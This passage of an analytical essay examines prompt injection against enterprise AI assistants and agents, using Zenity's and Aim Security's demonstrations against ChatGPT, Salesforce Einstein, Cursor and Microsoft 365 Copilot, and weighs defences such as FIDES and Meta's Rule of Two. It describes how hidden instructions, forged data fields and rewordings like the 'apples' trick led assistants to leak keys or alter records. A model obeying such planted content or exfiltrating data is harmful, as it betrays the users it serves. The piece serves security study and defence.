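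Copilot's design makes the third condition easy to meet. An ordinary application does only what its developers wrote, but Copilot combines its functions differently for each request. These functions include searching company data, searching the web and (with plugins) sending email. Bargury calls each combination a "just-in-time" application, which exists only for that request. An attacker who changes the request gets a different application with the same functions and the user's permissions.

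His general argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. An assistant is useful only if it can read its users' data.
2. Outsiders can write some of that data.
3. Models do not reliably separate data from instructions.
4. Useful assistants have capabilities that can cause harm.
5. Therefore, giving an assistant access to data exposes it to remote copilot execution.

The third premise has wide support beyond David C's analysis. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), a survey of how agents fail, calls it a basic weakness of current models. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) quotes the security experts Bruce Schneier and Barath Raghavan making the same point.

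The second premise makes "any data" too strong. An outsider can't plant instructions for an agent that reads only measurements from a company's own machines, unless the outsider has already broken into those machines. But companies often misjudge which of their data is internal, as the attacks below show.

Bargury also insists that ~RCE is a flaw in applications, not in models, because it comes from how developers combine a model with code and data. If he is right, a company that can't fix the model can still make its application safer.

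Bargury calls content with hidden malicious instructions "promptware", by analogy with malware. Companies scan incoming files for malware, accept that they will never eliminate it, and increasingly watch for suspicious behaviour instead of matching known files. He wants them to treat promptware the same way. The term also appears in Schneier on Security's *The Promptware Kill Chain*, which divides an attack into stages. It places reconnaissance after the break-in, whereas malware attackers usually do it before, because the attacker can make the hijacked model reveal what it has access to.

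### Three attacks from August 2025

At Black Hat in 2025, Bargury and his colleagues showed several zero-click attacks, which work without the victim doing anything unsafe, such as opening a link. Three of them test the argument on other companies' products.

One attack targeted ChatGPT users who had connected it to Google Drive. The attacker needed only the victim's email address, which they used to share a document with the victim. According to The Decoder's *Agent-based AI systems face growing threats from zero-click and one-click exploits*, the document hid its instructions in white text at font size 1. When the victim made an ordinary request, such as asking for a meeting summary, ChatGPT instead searched the Drive for API keys, the passwords that programs use to access other services. It then leaked them through an invisible image. In another version, the attacker planted a false memory,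 and ChatGPT later recommended a malicious software library to the victim. According to *Pwn the Enterprise*, OpenAI blocked the injection and paid Zenity a $1,111 bounty.

The attack on Einstein, the assistant in Salesforce's customer-management software, began with a public web form. Many companies automatically turn inquiries from such forms into cases in their sales database, and Zenity found hundreds of these setups by searching the web. The attacker submitted cases containing hidden instructions. When a sales representative asked about the latest cases, Einstein changed every customer's email address to one at the attacker's domain. Each new address encoded the original, so the attacker could tell where a message should have gone. The attack worked only if the user had enabled a certain kind of action.

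Zenity said that Salesforce had declined to fix the flaw, but Salesforce told SecurityWeek that it had fixed the flaw on 11 July, nearly four weeks before the talk (*Major Enterprise AI Assistants Can Be Abused for Data Theft, Manipulation*).

Cursor is a programming tool with an agent that can read a developer's files and run commands. Zenity connected it to Jira, a task-tracking system that some companies set up to turn support emails into tickets automatically. When a developer pointed Cursor at a ticket created from the attacker's email, it collected secret keys from the developer's computer and sent them out. Cursor had refused a plain request for API keys, but it complied when Zenity's Marina Simakov asked for "apples" and defined an apple as any text in the format of an access token. SC Media's *Sloppy AI defenses take cybersecurity back to the 1990s, researchers say* (2025) notes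 that the demonstration assumed "auto-run" mode, in which Cursor doesn't ask for approval at each step.

Cursor's maker called this a known issue and advised users to connect the tool only to sources of trusted content. The company largely conceded Bargury's point with that advice, because a tracker that accepts customer tickets isn't such a source.

In June 2025 Aim Security, a company separate from Zenity, disclosed a similar weakness in Microsoft 365 Copilot. Called EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711), it allowed one email to make Copilot leak confidential data without the user clicking anything. The email evaded Microsoft's injection classifier by addressing its instructions to the human recipient and never mentioning AI. The data went out as part of an image's web address, written in a notation that Copilot's filter missed. Microsoft fixed the flaw and said it had affected no customers.

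The four attacks entered through a shared file, a web form, a support ticket and an email, in products from four companies, so the weakness is general. Each attack also depended on the assistant having a capability that could cause harm. Einstein could edit contact records, for example, and Cursor could act without approval. An assistant without these capabilities would have read the same instructions and done much less damage.

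They were also demonstrations. In another of them, Google's Gemini assistant gave out false bank details. Google told SecurityWeek that it had since deployed defences against this type of attack, and that real attackers rarely used the technique. A year later, Zenity (2026) reported a real campaign. Criminals copied popular "skills" (packages of instructions that an agent loads for a particular task) and later added instructions to collect passwords and keys. But an agent is supposed to follow a skill, so this was closer to distributing malicious software than to hiding instructions in data.

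### False data needs no instructions

Bargury's argument doesn't fully explain his own payment demonstration, because the false account number is data. A model that perfectly separated data from instructions would disregard the email's order to ignore other documents, but it could still find the attacker's account number and repeat it.

In *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) measured the size of this gap. They divide an agent's input into instructions, trusted data and untrusted data. An email's sender address is trusted because the mail system supplies it, while the body is untrusted because the sender can write anything there. In instruction injection, the model treats part of the body as instructions, whereas in "agent data injection" it treats part of it as trusted data, such as a second email from a colleague. The agent then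 continues the user's task but relies on information supplied by the attacker.

Against the best agent defences in the study, instruction injection succeeded at most 0.7% of the time, while data injection succeeded up to 50%.

The attacker forges trusted data by imitating the punctuation that separates one field from the next. The imitation need not be exact, and it often works even when software has marked the characters as ordinary text. The attack succeeded against six models without special defences in 31% to 43% of tests on JSON, a common data format, and in 33% to 100% of tests on web-page data. In one case, a stranger's comment on a software project appeared to come from one of its maintainers, and coding agents ran the malicious commands in the comment.

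Bargury's email used a similar disguise, presenting the false account number as an excerpt from a company document. Sharbat's file about Microsoft's next chief executive worked without a disguise. Stopping such attacks requires checking where information came from. A company could, for example, let its assistant take bank details only from its supplier records, however convincing an email looked.

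### Soft and hard boundaries

Bargury divides defences into soft and hard boundaries. Soft boundaries, such as system prompts, training to resist injection, and filters that look for hidden instructions, rely on a trained model behaving as intended. Hard boundaries are limits that ordinary software enforces regardless of what the model writes. In Zenity Labs' *Why Aren’t We Making Any Progress In Security From AI* (July 2025), he argues that hard boundaries fail because of software bugs, which programmers can fix, while soft boundaries fail because they are statistical, so "there will always be a counter-example".

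He illustrates this with Copilot. In 2024, his team spent a long time finding out whether text that Copilot retrieved could make it start a web search. It could, so attackers could send out company data inside a search query. If Microsoft had assigned retrieval to a component that couldn't search the web, no email, however persuasive, could have made that component start a search.

This design works only if the limit also covers whatever receives the component's output. If the component passes the email's text to a second model that can search the web, the hidden instructions may go with it. Rich Harang, an Nvidia researcher who spoke at the same conference as Bargury in 2025, described the principle as "once tainted, always untrusted", according to SC Media.

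Hard boundaries have also failed. Bargury's post gave three existing examples: Copilot didn't display images, ChatGPT checked an image's address before loading it, and Einstein didn't read the records it retrieved. He said each would hold until someone found a bypass. EchoLeak had already got an image past Copilot's filter, and within three weeks his own team presented attacks that bypassed the other two. Vendors can fix such bugs, as he says, but a customer may not know about one until somebody exploits it.

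His main reservation about hard boundaries is that they make agents less useful. He complained that vendors competing for customers were removing these boundaries one by one.

### Limiting what an agent can do

Microsoft released FIDES, a more flexible hard boundary, in May 2026 as an experimental feature for developers building their own agents. FIDES labels each piece of data by whether it is trusted and how confidential it is. Anything the agent derives from several pieces gets the strictest of their labels. Before the agent acts, ordinary software checks the labels against the rules for that action.

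Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) gives the example of an agent that handles public bug reports. In one report, a stranger instructs it to read a file of secrets and post the contents as a reply. The model may follow the instruction and read the file. But the file is labelled private and the reply would be public, so the software blocks the reply or asks a person to approve it.

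*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025) tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a set of simulated tasks with attacks planted in the data. An agent running on GPT-4o carried out 152 of the attackers' tasks without protection and none with FIDES enforcing its rules. The table shows the tradeoff, as the percentage of ordinary tasks the agent completed when there was no attack.

| Setting | No protection | Labels and rules alone | FIDES |
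|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0 | 37.0 | 59.0 |
| Travel | 70.0 | 73.0 | 41.0 |
| Banking | 98.8 | 37.5 | 52.5 |
| Slack (workplace chat) | 93.3 | 20.0 | 47.6 |

FIDES usually does better than labels and rules alone because it can hide untrusted text from the main model. A second model, which has no tools, reads the text and answers questions about it. Better models also help FIDES complete more tasks. With o1, an OpenAI reasoning model, it completed 68% of the travel tasks.

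Even with better models, FIDES will still block some legitimate tasks. Many of the banking tasks told the agent to read a file and follow its instructions. FIDES blocked them as designed, because a rule strict enough to stop attackers from using data as instructions also stops users from doing so.

FIDES also protects actions more than answers. The study's final count excluded attacks that only altered text, and Microsoft tells developers they can do without FIDES if the worst outcome is "a wrong answer, not a wrong action". In the payment demonstration, the attack consisted of giving the user a wrong answer. Labels could still help if users saw them. Microsoft's *Information-flow control* suggests approval messages that highlight where untrusted data came from. A notice that the account number came from an outside email would have exposed the false reference.

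Meta proposed a simpler approach in *Agents Rule of Two* (2025). Under this rule, an agent working without human supervision should do no more than two of three things in a session: process untrustworthy input, access private data or sensitive systems, and change things or communicate externally.

The limits on an agent depend on which property the developer restricts. In Meta's examples, a travel assistant reads the web and has access to the user's details, so it must ask before it books anything. A web-research agent can send requests anywhere but works without the user's logins. A coding agent with access to internal systems reads only material from approved authors.

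Bargury welcomes the rule in *Agents Rule of Two* as a sign that hard boundaries are catching on. But in his comments on the paper, he asks how an email assistant is supposed to separate untrusted spam from the private messages in the same inbox. He also thinks filtering code by author would be very difficult, because programmers don't sign most of their changes.

The rule would not have prevented the payment attack either. Copilot had two of the three properties, since it read untrusted email and private files, and the employee supplied the third by making the transfer.

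### Is better training enough?

Bargury's critics can point to large improvements in soft boundaries. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* describes an early benchmark of 1,054 cases, in which injected instructions hijacked a GPT-4 agent about a quarter of the time. But small, older models remain highly vulnerable. In *Your Agent is More Brittle Than You Think* (2026), the simplest form of attack hijacked an agent running on Qwen-2.5-14B in all 144 tests.

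A public challenge in 2026 had a very different result. Fernando Irarrázaval invited people to email his AI assistant and try to make it reveal a secret. The assistant ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, with a short list of rules against obeying emails. About 2,000 people made 6,000 attempts, and none succeeded. Willison (2026) was surprised but wrote that the result matched what he had been seeing.

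Bargury had anticipated this reply in his 2025 post. He acknowledged that benchmark scores were rising, and that the best case for soft boundaries was that a sufficiently capable AI might enforce them strictly. But he answered that "hackers don't care about what happens most of the time", because they need only one exception.

How much this matters depends on the success rate and on how many attempts the attacker can make. The highest success rate that Choi and colleagues found for instruction injection against the best defences was 0.7%. If each email independently had that chance of working, 100 emails would give the attacker about a 50% chance of success. No successes in 6,000 attempts suggests a rate below about 0.05%, and at 0.05%, 100 emails would give about a 5% chance of success. Real attempts aren't independent, since attackers learn from their failures, but large numbers of emails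 also attract attention. During the challenge, Google suspended an account because too many emails were arriving.

The challenge also tested only whether the assistant would leak a secret, and resistance to leaking may not carry over to giving false answers. In the tests by Zhurekbay and colleagues, planted instructions worked better on GPT-5.2 than on the older GPT-4o. A model can learn to resist an email that asks for passwords, but giving an account number in reply to a question about a supplier looks like ordinary work.

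Bargury has since changed how he describes the problem. Zenity's *RSA Conference 2026* lists a talk by him on 23 March at the San Francisco security conference. Snyder (2026), in *This Week in AI Security*, reported from the conference that Zenity wanted to reframe prompt injection as "persuasion". Bargury told The Register that "AI is just gullible", according to *Enterprise AI Agents Remain Dangerously Vulnerable to Simple Text-Based Attacks* (2026), an AI-written article in The Daily Perspective based on the interview.

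The comparison with persuasion fits the evidence better than his earlier one with remote code execution. Injected code normally runs once it gets through, but persuasion can fail. The attacker then tries different words, as Simakov did with her apples.

His latest attacks targeted web browsers with built-in agents, including Claude in Chrome, Perplexity's Comet and OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas. At Black Hat in August 2026, he and his colleague Stav Cohen showed that instructions hidden in ordinary content could take over a user's accounts without the user clicking anything. The weakness affected every major agentic browser they tested, according to Zenity. Some vendors patched it quickly, while others said the browser was working as intended. In *PleaseFix*, Bargury (2026) criticizes the makers of these browsers for relying mainly on model safety training.

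Zenity's summary gives no success rates for these attacks, so the attacks don't show that trained resistance has stopped improving. They are also compatible with the result of the email challenge, because a model can withstand thousands of emails from volunteers and still fail against specialists who have studied the product around it.
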